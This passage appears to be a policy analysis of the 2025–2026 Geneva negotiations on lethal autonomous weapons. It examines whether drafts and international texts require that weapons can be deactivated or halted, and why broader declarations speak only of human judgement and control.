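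The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) lists five measures through which states "should ensure" context-appropriate human judgement and control. The fourth is to ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" and/or to equip them with "self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms". The "and/or" lets states do either or both.

Because of those two words, an army could comply by fitting each drone with a timer that destroys it when its battery runs low, even if nobody could order it home. The first half of the sentence is closer to a stop provision, but it doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon. "Timely" is also open to interpretation. A minute might be soon enough for a drone circling above the road, but five seconds would be too long for one diving on a milk tanker.

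The other four measures concern the chain of command, limits on the weapon's targets and range, changes to its mission, and a defined perimeter. The list opens with "inter alia", so governments could add their own measures. The whole text was provisional, because the experts worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was.

The clause seems to have become simpler by the summer. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement its delegate Bonnie Docherty gave to the group on 1 September, lists an "ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the points in the July draft that states should retain. Delegates from Ecuador, Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates described the chair's wording in much the same way that afternoon, adding that the deactivation should be timely.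 None of the four speakers mentioned self-destruction as an alternative. If the drafters had removed that option, a battery timer would no longer obviously satisfy the clause, although "neutralize" is loose enough that a government might still argue that it did.

### "Throughout the operation of the system"

The main dispute that afternoon was over a neighbouring sentence about what control means. To bring governments closer together, in den Bosch had suggested new wording in August. He changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", and wrote that people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine", based on the attack's anticipated effects, that it will comply with the laws of war.

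Norway objected that this could make a decision before launch sufficient. Its delegate pointed out that the laws of war require attackers to take constant care, and so to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan also worried that a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that its weapon would behave lawfully, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards. In the drone case, the officer's judgement about the road and the fuel trucks may have been reasonable at launch. Under the chair's wording, a government could argue that nothing more was required when the milk tankers appeared.

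Ireland proposed an alternative that would require people, however they exercise control, to judge whether an attack is lawful and, "throughout the operation of the system", to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment". The proposal does not mention deactivation, but an officer who has concluded that drones are attacking civilians can only give effect to that judgment by stopping or redirecting them. Ireland's wording therefore comes closer to presupposing a means of stopping a weapon than any phrase about human control in the REAIM documents or the Assembly's resolutions.

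Singapore's delegate objected to the phrase, according to the United Nations transcript. Singapore thought it implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of an autonomous weapon and be impossible to implement. It gave the example of air defence, where missiles can arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have time "to intervene meaningfully".

Some invented round numbers show how strong this objection is. Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 1,000 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away, 20 seconds before it would hit. The ship's interceptors also fly at 1,000 metres a second and have to meet the missile at least five kilometres out. The missile will reach that point 15 seconds after detection, and an interceptor needs five seconds to get there, so the interceptor must launch within 10 seconds of detection. If the software takes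 four of those seconds to identify the missile, an officer who has to approve the launch has six seconds left. If four missiles arrive together and each needs separate approval, the officer has a second and a half for each.

Nobody can make a careful legal judgement in a second and a half. An officer in that position would either approve everything the software proposed or hesitate and lose the ship. If Ireland's wording meant that a person must approve every shot, Singapore would be right to reject it.

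But halting a faulty battery is a different task from approving each shot. Suppose the battery mistakes a passenger aircraft for a missile and fires an interceptor every four seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to recognise the mistake and press a button will be too late to prevent the first three launches but will prevent the rest. The officer only needs to notice that something has gone badly wrong, and doesn't have to judge any single shot correctly in advance. The Pentagon's category of operator-supervised weapons rests on the same distinction.

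This answer leaves some hard problems, including what happens to the three interceptors already in the air. If the aircraft was 20 kilometres away, the first interceptor is about halfway there when the officer presses the button. It can still destroy itself in time if it can receive an abort signal. Otherwise, the halt protects only the next aircraft. Finland's delegate made the more general point that every weapon has "a point of no return beyond which an attack can no longer be aborted". For this reason, Finland would have deleted "throughout the operation of the system" from the Irish proposal.

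Finland added that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can break off an attack at any point, even after direct human control has ended. This is an advantage over an ordinary shell, but it depends on the weapon detecting its own mistake, so the software would not call off an attack by drones that had confused milk with fuel.

Halting the battery can also do harm. While it is off, the ship has no defence against a real missile. An interceptor must launch within ten seconds of the missile being detected, so the crew would have even less time to switch the battery back on. The officer must therefore decide which error is more likely, and may reasonably wait for a second bad launch before acting. A rule requiring that the crew be able to stop the battery does not specify when they should do so.

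The ship's crew are a few metres from the controls, so communication is less of a problem for them than for the officer in charge of the twelve drones. That officer may have several minutes to think, but enemy jamming may have cut the radio link. Air defence, which Singapore chose as its example, is therefore a hard case for approving attacks but a fairly easy one for halting them, at least until the interceptor leaves the launcher. With long-range drones, attacks are often easier to approve than to halt.

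A weapon can be designed to stop by itself when it loses its link. China's delegate mentioned that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically once disconnected. This would bring the drones down, or send them home, whenever the officer lost the ability to call them back. It would also let the enemy defeat them with a jammer, which is why armies want weapons that keep operating without a link. Neither Singapore's objection nor the distinction between approving and halting resolves this conflict between being able to stop a weapon and keeping it useful under jamming.

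Norway's reply to Singapore was narrower. Its delegate took the Irish wording to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment, but not that they need constant direct control. Norway offered a version of the sentence that explicitly ruled out constant direct control and mentioned reassessment when circumstances change. This works fairly well for the 20-second missile, because the law hardly requires a fresh judgement about every incoming missile. It works less well for a drone without a radio link. When tankers replace trucks on the road, the law does require a new judgement, but nobody can apply it to the drone. On Norway's reading, an army would have to avoid using such a drone where circumstances might change, for instance by keeping the flight very short.

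Pakistan, which had asked in 2024 for a treaty clause on interrupting and deactivating weapons, thought the two sides were closer than they seemed, since the United States had also spoken of giving effect to human judgement. They disagreed over what this requires. If it only requires personnel to act carefully, a diligent commander has done enough, whatever the weapon can do. Pakistan's delegate replied that care is "a standard of conduct", whereas capacity is "an ability to act". Care may prevent most mistakes with a weapon that nobody can stop, but it cannot halt a mistake already under way.

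### A requirement or an example

Governments also disagreed about the deactivation measure. Some wanted to change its wording, while others wanted to change the opening line of the list, which determined whether the measures were obligatory.

| | Wording on deactivation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" | Self-destruction can take its place |
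| United States, September 2026 | Neutralise or deactivate a weapon that has outlived its military purpose | "to the extent feasible" |
| United States, additional measure | "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" | "to the extent feasible" |
| China, September 2026 | Build in "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" | "as needed" |

The American delegate disliked "in a timely manner", because the laws of war do not set abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. The United States proposed instead that states neutralise or deactivate a weapon when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated", an idea taken from Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which regulates landmines. This wording clearly covers a mine that is still armed years after the front has moved, and it would also cover drones still hunting fuel trucks after a ceasefire.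 It fits less well when the drones attack milk tankers instead of fuel trucks, since they still have a military purpose but are pursuing it badly. The Political Declaration's term "unintended behavior" covers the attacks on milk tankers but not the drones still hunting fuel trucks after a ceasefire.

The second American proposal closes that gap. It would have states take measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, "or otherwise to monitor and intervene" in the weapon's operation. The delegate presented it as a response to Ireland's concern that a long time might pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects, and noted that the group had accepted a similar idea in 2019. The United States, which opposes a binding treaty, offered the fullest list of ways to halt a weapon of any government that afternoon.

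However, both proposals apply only "to the extent feasible". The United States regarded a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm as always necessary, but said that deactivating a weapon or intervening in its operation was sometimes not feasible. The American wording does not specify when feasibility should be judged, which matters because the answer can change over time. If a drone was built without a radio link, the army cannot recall it on the day of the attack, but it could have required a link when it ordered the drone.

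China's proposal would at least have settled that question, because it began with the words "When developing" and so put the duty on states at the stage when engineers can still add a recall command. But the capability only had to be "appropriate" and built in "as needed", presumably as judged by the state developing the weapon. China also treated self-destruction as part of the same capability. Its delegate called human control the core of the text but opposed any wording that might require it constantly and throughout an attack.

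The ICRC gave the most precise reading of the chair's version. Its delegate said that the laws of war require human control over a weapon's effects, which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit, but agreed that they do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The ICRC regarded the listed measures as the minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details could vary. It noted that the measure on deactivation already contained the word "can", so a user must be able to do what is listed but need not always do it. Under this reading, each of the drones needs a recall command, and the officer decides whether to use it. This modest requirement would still exclude a weapon that nobody can deactivate.

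In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the session, the ICRC urged states not to lose the "current level of detail" in the measures. It also wanted two additions that would make halting necessary less often: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example of the risk was a civilian bus that carries soldiers but goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. The same reasoning applies to a commercial tanker lorry that delivers fuel to an army one day and milk to a dairy the next. Drones restricted to armoured vehicles would not target the lorry.

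Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep the measures. Docherty asked states to adopt the July draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Pakistan said the word order mattered because, if the text refers to "human judgment" but only to "control", a reader might conclude that a machine can supply the control. Israel supported the reversed order for nearly the opposite reason. It thought that "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, suggested ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, whereas people could also exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

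States were similarly divided over the opening line. Israel wanted it to introduce measures that states "can include, where appropriate". Australia could not accept a text that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh answered that expressions such as "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional. Sri Lanka went further than most, arguing that timely deactivation requires real-time control. The United Arab Emirates asked for flexibility on most points but called deactivation an important guarantee if a weapon departs from its task or from the law.

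Norway preferred the chair's opening line because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted them mandatory but would accept the line, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." The compromise would have kept deactivation in the text and postponed deciding whether anyone had to provide for it.

### A limit on the number of attacks

One other measure could have halted the drones, though nobody described it as a way of stopping a weapon. The December text allowed for limits on "the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake autonomously. In den Bosch removed this from his August suggestions, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to put it back. Norway's delegate called it "a very practical way" to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions, if the weapon needed a new authorisation to continue once it reached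 the limit.

Suppose the army had set a limit of three vehicles for the whole group of drones. After the third strike, all the drones would circle and wait for the officer, who could look at the pictures, see burning milk tankers and refuse permission to continue. Three drivers might have died by then instead of twelve. This arrangement also copes with jamming better than a recall command does, because the attack stops unless the officer's permission gets through. However, the drones would need a way to count strikes as a group, and an enemy could still halt the attack by jamming the permission.

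Denmark welcomed the removal of the limit. Others considered the limit redundant because the text already mentioned the scale of an operation. But an army can limit scale by sending fewer drones, without giving anyone a chance to reconsider after the third strike. Air defences would need a much higher limit or none, because a ship that has shot down three missiles cannot wait for permission to shoot at the fourth.

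### What the experts adopted

On the evening of 4 September, with the text unfinished, in den Bosch "stopped the clock" and moved the talks to another room. The experts adopted the report by consensus, formally on 4 September, though Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory committee the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, he told delegates that the report required control and human judgement, specified how people exercise them, and listed relevant measures. Although the reversed word order had been adopted, Human Rights Watch counted the requirement among the report's positive elements, along with restrictions on weapons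 that cannot comply with the laws of war.

The final text no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, or to the weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening widely supported provisions. Removing the reference to design and development matters most for halting the weapons, because the December text required states to take the measures into account when designing a weapon. Without that duty, a government could more easily buy drones with no recall command and later say that recalling them was not feasible.

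*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, compared the final report with the June text and found further deletions. The experts had removed the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, the limit on the number of engagements, and the rule that a weapon in operation cannot substantially change its targets or mission without human approval.

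According to the magazine, some of the objections to the ban came suddenly in the last days. They baffled Austria's delegate, because the ban had long been in the draft unchallenged. The United States considered the ban redundant, because another paragraph already required states to use the weapons lawfully. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm, but doesn't require states to be able to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that it had asked only for predictable weapons, not for absolute predictability.

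These deletions also make it more important to have a way to stop the weapon. Italy had defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements, because they help the people responsible understand how a weapon reaches its results. An officer who knows which features the drones use to identify a fuel truck is more likely to foresee that they will misidentify a shiny milk tanker. If the weapon is less predictable, the officer is more likely to discover the problem during the attack, when only stopping the weapon will help.

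The accounts by Human Rights Watch, 한겨레21 and In den Bosch do not show whether the final list of measures includes deactivation, or whether any such measure follows the chair's wording or one of the American and Chinese alternatives. Human Rights Watch asked states on 1 September to keep the measure, and did not include it among the losses six days later. This would be good evidence that the measure was kept if the list of losses were complete, but the list also omits the limit on engagements and the rule on changing a weapon's mission. Human Rights Watch had asked states to keep both, and 한겨레21 found that they had been removed. In den Bosch's reference to "relevant measures" is too general to settle the matter.

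The governments that joined the consensus also did not all accept the requirement for control in the same sense. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, it added that they should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This reading does not exclude a recall command, which an officer might use only rarely, but it makes it easier for a government to argue that control exercised before launch is enough.

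Russia welcomed the report, but told the preparatory committee that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of human control for themselves. It saw no convincing case for new limits or bans. Russia held the same position in 2024, although it described deactivation that year as one of its own methods of control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiating a protocol.

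### Which weapons the report covers

The experts agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon for the purposes of the CCW, which determines which systems any future deactivation clause would apply to. Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition. It covers weapons and other technology that work together if they are *capable* of finding, choosing and attacking a target, and of killing people in doing so, without a human operator stepping in.

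In den Bosch stressed that a system's capabilities matter, not its designers' intentions. An air defence battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon if its fire can kill people, even when its crew approve every shot by hand. Singapore and other states with such batteries have good reason to care about the wording on control.

He also recorded an understanding that a weapon is still autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it chooses among them, as the drones do with fuel trucks on the road. By implication, a weapon might fall outside the definition if the officer pointed it at one particular convoy. The officer could need to halt that attack just as urgently, for instance if the convoy turned out to be carrying refugees, but a clause on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

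The definition may cover more than its drafters meant. Sari points out that in a network of sensors and software, one component may process data that another weapon then uses to strike. Read literally, the definition could include any component capable of contributing to such a strike. Targeting software at headquarters might then be part of the weapon, although the REAIM documents and resolution 79/239 treat such software as a separate concern. It would then be unclear whether a duty to be able to deactivate the weapon applied to the drones, the software or both. Sari thinks such gaps in the definition are likely to come up again in any future negotiations.

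### The review conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's review conference, which was due to meet from 16 to 20 November, endorse the agreed elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue. They did not recommend negotiating a treaty. By then 76 states supported such negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties, which is a majority, but the CCW makes decisions by consensus.

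The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to continue working towards a possible accord by 2028. Reuters reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had made the agreement weaker than many wanted. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributed the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia in particular. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a majority of states had favoured a binding agreement, but countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

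The new mandate gives Ireland, Norway and Pakistan another two years to argue that people must be able to act on their judgement after launch. Under the consensus rule, they will need to persuade Singapore, Finland and the United States, or find wording that all of them can accept. The word "feasible" is the most likely basis for a compromise, because it already appears in the CCW's protocols and because a requirement to design weapons so that halting them *is* feasible could make it reasonably strict. The talks could produce a protocol that obliges the states that join it to give their officers a recall command. They could also produce a political document, under which a government that bought drones without a recall command would face criticism but would not be breaking the law.

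## Why the broad texts speak of human control and not of stopping

Diplomats in Geneva wrote a sentence about deactivating weapons and argued over it for months, but it does not appear in the REAIM documents or the General Assembly's resolutions. There are six plausible explanations. Governments may have needed wording that nobody would reject. They may have wanted only to organise a discussion, or found that "stop" meant too many things across military AI. Each forum may have left the detail to another. Governments with different doctrines may have been able to agree on the words "judgement" and "control". Perhaps hardly anyone proposed a stop provision.

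All six sound convincing if the REAIM documents are the only evidence. Other texts make it possible to test them:

| Text | Support | Scope | Tells states how to act | Mentions stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | About 55 states | All military AI | Yes | Yes, as an example |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | 61 states | All military AI | In general terms | No |
| A Coruña Pathways, 2026 | 45 states | All military AI | Yes | No |
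| Resolution 80/57, 2025 | 164 votes | Autonomous weapons | Hardly | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 votes | Nuclear command systems | Yes | No |
| Geneva rolling text, December 2025 | A draft that needs consensus | Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes |

### Wording that nobody rejects

A government that wants more signatures has to accept a less detailed text. The history of the Political Declaration gives this some support. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, no government had announced its endorsement of the February version, which had a firmer clause on deactivation, by late October 2023. The softer November version had 47 endorsers within weeks. The drafters had made other changes too, so the softer clause doesn't fully explain the increase.

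The need for support is a poor explanation for why the broad texts leave out even an example of deactivation. In spring 2024, Fox News reported that the United States and 54 partners had endorsed the declaration. That is two fewer than the 57 states behind the Call to Action and ten more than the 45 that the Spanish Foreign Ministry lists for the Pathways. If mentioning deactivation discouraged governments, the declaration should have drawn fewer endorsements than the Pathways. The comparison is imperfect, because American diplomats recruited endorsers for the declaration and their government did not endorse the Pathways. But it gives no sign that mentioning deactivation reduced support.

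The Geneva talks support the same conclusion. Any party to the CCW can block an outcome, and the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in March 2026 that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on (Al-Monitor, 2026). Yet the December draft included deactivation, and according to its opening lines the group had "provisionally found consensus" on the formulations. Provisional agreement commits a government to little, so the draft is weaker evidence than an adopted text would be.

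The general wording of resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, also failed to win over the governments that mattered most, as no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report these states' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan, which abstained, wanted the resolution to cover more risks. None of these objections concerns how specific the wording on control was. Adding a clause on taking faulty software offline would not have lost the sponsors any nuclear-armed state's vote, though it might have lost them some of the 118 votes they received.

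The drafters' wish for broad support can therefore explain why they avoided requiring an off switch for every system, but not why they avoided mentioning one at all.

### Texts that organise a discussion

Much of what the General Assembly has adopted on military AI is close to a meeting agenda, which would not be expected to specify how to stop a system. In resolution 80/57, for example, the Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Bruun and colleagues describe many of the international conversations on AI and security in 2025 as still exploratory, with governments agreeing on terms and listing concerns before they looked for remedies. This early stage is a good explanation for why the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general speak of human control and not of stopping.

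This explanation doesn't account for the UN General Assembly's nuclear resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that states maintain human control and oversight, and urges nuclear powers to publish policies under which their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The preamble lists malfunction, intrusion and hallucinations (false outputs that an AI system presents as fact). Any of these would be a good reason to take a system out of service, but the Assembly does not mention stopping one.

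Nuclear command may be a special case. The same network carries orders to launch and orders to stand down, so a commander who shuts it down may lose the means of preventing a war. Governments might also fear that an enemy would find the shutdown switch. The sponsors could have dealt with this by limiting the clause to the AI components and excluding the radios and cables, but it is unknown whether they considered doing so.

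The Pathways are the other exception, because they go well beyond organising a discussion. According to the text REAIM issued, governments at A Coruña recommended certification of AI systems, audit trails, digital forensics and the appointment of a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". They could also have recommended a way to call back a drone during an attack, since they were willing to recommend a forensic examination of its software afterwards.

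### Too many kinds of system

Stopping means different things for different military AI systems. For a payroll program, it means paying people the same amount as last month until somebody fixes the program. For targeting software, it might mean suspending it for one brigade, and for a drone, it means ordering it home. An official clearing a clause on "halting military AI" would have to ask what it meant for each of these, and for missile warning and hospital schedules as well.

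But Steene and Jenks confirm that the Political Declaration's paragraph on deactivation applies to "any and all military AI capabilities". The word "appropriate" was enough to allow for the differences between these capabilities.

The breadth of these texts made a stop provision harder to write, but it isn't the reason nobody wrote one. The Assembly's three resolutions on autonomous weapons up to 2025 cover only one class of system, for which stopping has a fairly clear meaning, and they don't mention it either. In Seoul, the REAIM drafters limited "human judgement and control" to "the use of force", which excluded payroll and logistics, and they could have limited a recall command in the same way.

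### Leaving the detail to another forum

For weapons, this explanation has the best evidence. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements they were drafting in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues think the Geneva mandate made governments cautious elsewhere because they were waiting for its result. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) wrote a briefing note, *AI in the Military Domain*, to help governments answer the Assembly's 2024 request for views on military AI. The note repeated the Assembly's instruction to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. At A Coruña, the states took note of the Geneva talks and described REAIM as a way to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives".

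If governments were leaving the matter to Geneva, wording on deactivation should have turned up there, and it did.

The Netherlands and South Korea led both REAIM and the Assembly's resolutions on military AI, and RSIS cites this shared sponsorship to argue that the Assembly's work complements REAIM rather than competing with it. The Netherlands also supplied the Geneva chair, so Dutch diplomats helped shape both the texts that include deactivation and those that omit it. This only weakly suggests that they divided the work on purpose, because a chair does not write on behalf of his own government and the Dutch submission of 2024 had not asked for deactivation.

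The explanation does not hold for decision-support systems. The CCW deals with weapons, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance are limited to non-military uses. Software that proposes a stretch of road to attack fits best in the General Assembly's work on military AI, but no resolution there so far contains wording on suspending such software. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe the recent UN discussions as adding a new forum on the subject. That may help, but it also gives the older forums one more body to leave the details to.

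### Judgement and control, side by side

Negotiators who cannot agree sometimes choose words that each side can read in its own way, a practice diplomats call constructive ambiguity. The standard example is Security Council resolution 242 of 1967, whose English text calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel took this to mean some of the territories, while Arab governments took it to mean all of them. Leaving out "the" before "territories" made it possible to agree on a text, but the dispute over the territories continued.

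The phrase "human judgement and control" similarly includes the term each side prefers. Under Pentagon policy, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Dozens of other governments want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon's directive for diverging from the position of most states. Bruun and colleagues say that the chair's phrase in Geneva, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was an attempt to bridge such differences.

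In 2025 most states endorsed the phrase human control and judgement without agreeing on its legal meaning. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC thought that the laws of war already implied a requirement for both. The United States regarded them as useful guidance on obeying the law, but not as legal requirements in themselves. India and Israel were unsure whether the phrase applied to design, deployment and use alike. All of them could discuss the same draft without first settling these questions.

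Another part of the Geneva text shows how this kind of drafting can go wrong. The experts' earlier drafts defined an autonomous weapon as "functionally integrated" components. In den Bosch changed this to components "operating together", which he said meant the same but avoided words that delegations might understand differently. Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, doubts that the meaning is the same. Sari's example is a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new wording. A duty to be able to deactivate the weapon could then, absurdly, extend to the station.

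A text can also become more ambiguous step by step, when one side keeps rejecting clearer wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the wording through the last night of the CCW's review conference in November. Most governments wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. It then became an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", and at about two in the morning "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Each version let governments say that work on a treaty was continuing and let Russia say that it had never agreed to negotiate one.

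But an ambiguous phrase can explain only why two governments accept the same sentence about control, not why the broad texts omit deactivation. The rolling text has the ambiguous phrase at the top and lists deactivation below it as one of the means. The two nouns also appear together in only some of the broad texts. The Call to Action refers to "oversight", resolution 80/57 to "the role of humans", and the Pathways to "human judgement" alone. The pairing helps to explain the wording of the Seoul Blueprint and resolution 79/239, but not why they omit deactivation.

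### Few proposals

At least twenty of the 73 states that sent their views to the UN in 2024 mentioned interrupting or deactivating a weapon. For autonomous weapons, then, the broad texts' omission of stopping can't be explained by nobody having raised it.

Governments may well have given little thought to halting military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states answered the Assembly's request for views in 2025, and Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on this subject than on autonomous weapons. Their account of the UN's summary of these answers mentions measures against malfunctions, clear limits on where and how armies may use a system, less biased data and software that people can understand. It also lists eleven priorities for future talks, from definitions to data, but a power to suspend software is not among them. Russia's submission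 did mention deactivation, but twenty submissions had done so the year before.

The broad texts' focus on human control rather than stopping fits how people usually picture the problem. A runaway drone clearly needs an off switch, but it seems an officer can simply ignore bad advice from software. The case for suspending the software becomes clear only when hundreds of officers are receiving the same bad advice and few of them have time to check it.

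### What drafting records would settle

Two explanations hold up together for the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The sponsors wanted to keep a discussion going, and they left the content to the talks in Geneva. The first explanation also holds up for the resolutions on military AI in general, as does the small number of proposals. Breadth of scope is not a sufficient explanation for any of the texts, and none of the six explanations accounts well for the nuclear resolution.

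The REAIM documents are the hardest to judge because so little is known about how governments wrote them. For the Geneva talks, Reaching Critical Will has collected dated drafts and working papers, including a background paper from the chair on human judgement and control. In a United Nations transcript (2026), in den Bosch introduces a revised draft report on the day he circulated it, eight weeks after the first version. REAIM does not seem to have a comparable public record. Without drafts of the Blueprint, it is conjecture whether some government objected to a deactivation clause or nobody proposed one. If an early draft contained such a clause and a later one did not, that would be strong evidence of an objection. If no draft ever contained one, it would be more likely that nobody proposed it.

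Copying may matter more than any of the six. Drafters like to reuse words that officials have already cleared, as they did in the Political Declaration and resolution 79/239. Steene and Jenks trace even the declaration's wording on bias to the Pentagon's principles and a similar NATO text. In the preamble of resolution 80/23, the Assembly quotes a joint statement in which China and the United States promised to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and a similar statement by France and the United Kingdom. Repeating the nuclear powers' own words was shrewd, but neither statement mentions switching anything off, so a resolution built on them was unlikely to do so.

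Copying does not explain Seoul, where the drafters had the Political Declaration's phrase on deactivation to hand and left it out.

### Whether control implies an ability to stop

The omission would matter less if "control" already included the power to stop, and there is a good argument that it does. To control something is to be able to change what it does. Once the twelve drones are in the air, an officer who cannot change anything they do is only watching them. Being able to call off the attack is about the least that control could involve, since an officer who can steer a drone to a new target can also steer it into an empty field. So an officer who controls the drones in flight must be able to stop the attack. The Philippines took this view in its 2024 submission to the UN.

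Control over the use of force can be understood as deciding well beforehand, which implies no ability to stop an attack once it has begun. A gunner firing an ordinary artillery shell chooses the target, the angle and the moment. Nobody can call the shell back, yet few people would say that the gunner had no control. A commander who studies the road, chooses the drones and decides when to launch them can claim the same kind of control, even without any power over them afterwards.

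The two cases differ in how much is still undecided at launch. If the shell is in the air for 40 seconds, a tanker lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres before it lands. The gunner knows where the shell will land and can see whether a lorry is anywhere near, so the decision to fire settles what the shell will hit. If the drones search for 40 minutes, the same lorry can arrive from 40 kilometres away, and the commander cannot know at launch which vehicles will be on the road. The commander therefore decides only where the drones will look and what they will look for.

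Control over an attack can therefore come from prediction or from intervention. If a commander can foresee the effects closely enough and limit them, a recall command adds little. The less a commander can foresee, the more control depends on being able to intervene, and for a long search on a public road, intervention may be the only means of control. So control requires an ability to stop the attack for some weapons but not for all.

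The term "human control" also leaves open who has control, and over what. An operator may lose the radio link to twelve drones while a general can still cancel a second wave. The operator then has no control over the attack, though the general still controls the campaign. A government that has promised only "human control" can cite the general's role as evidence that it kept its promise.

Drafters have not treated it as settled either that human control includes a means of stopping a system. In the November version of the Political Declaration, reproduced in the U.S. State Department text, paragraph G concerns personnel making judgements on the use of a system and paragraph J concerns deactivating it. Paragraph J would be partly redundant if good judgement included a means of stopping. The Geneva draft instead lists deactivation among the measures for ensuring judgement and control, which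 makes it a part of control, or at least a means to it. The ICRC (2026) valued the draft's specific measures as practical guidance on what human judgement and control involve, and would hardly have needed to defend them if every government already read them into the word "control".

A general promise of control is thus a reasonable basis for arguing that an army needs a recall command for a particular weapon. But the argument depends on facts about the weapon and where it is used, which the army usually knows better than its critics do.

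### For and against general wording

People who defend general wording mainly argue that it adapts to new technology, keeps governments in the process, and lets each army work out rules that suit its own equipment.

One strong reason for the broad wording is that it leaves room for different technical means of control. If the governments in The Hague had required a radio link to every drone in 2023, they would have ruled out weapons that return by themselves when they lose contact, which can be safer under jamming than a drone that flies on. In their 2025 submissions, many states asked for flexible and realistic rules based on how armies use AI rather than on the technology itself. An article in the *American Journal of International Law* also describes flexibility for armed forces as a feature of the American approach to responsible AI.

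The evidence for the second explanation is weaker, because many of the governments present at Seoul and A Coruña did not endorse even the mild wording adopted there. A stop provision might have reduced support further, though the Political Declaration suggests that the loss would have been small if the provision had been worded softly enough.

Going slowly also has drawbacks. According to Carnegie Council, Alexi Drew, an adviser to the ICRC, complained that people at the Seoul summit accepted a timetable of years while companies just outside the doors were "actively selling the very systems" that needed regulation. Armies that buy drones without a recall command this year may still be flying them when governments agree on one.

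The case for national rules is better, provided that governments write them. In the RSIS commentary on the Blueprint, Harjani thought that regions and countries would need the freedom to decide what was important and practicable. A country with a few coastal patrol drones does not need the American bureaucracy of senior reviews. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly likewise used general language, urging nuclear powers to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control. Mennesson and Harjani note that states still have to define control and decide what counts as oversight. The published policies would at least show how each nuclear power had done this.

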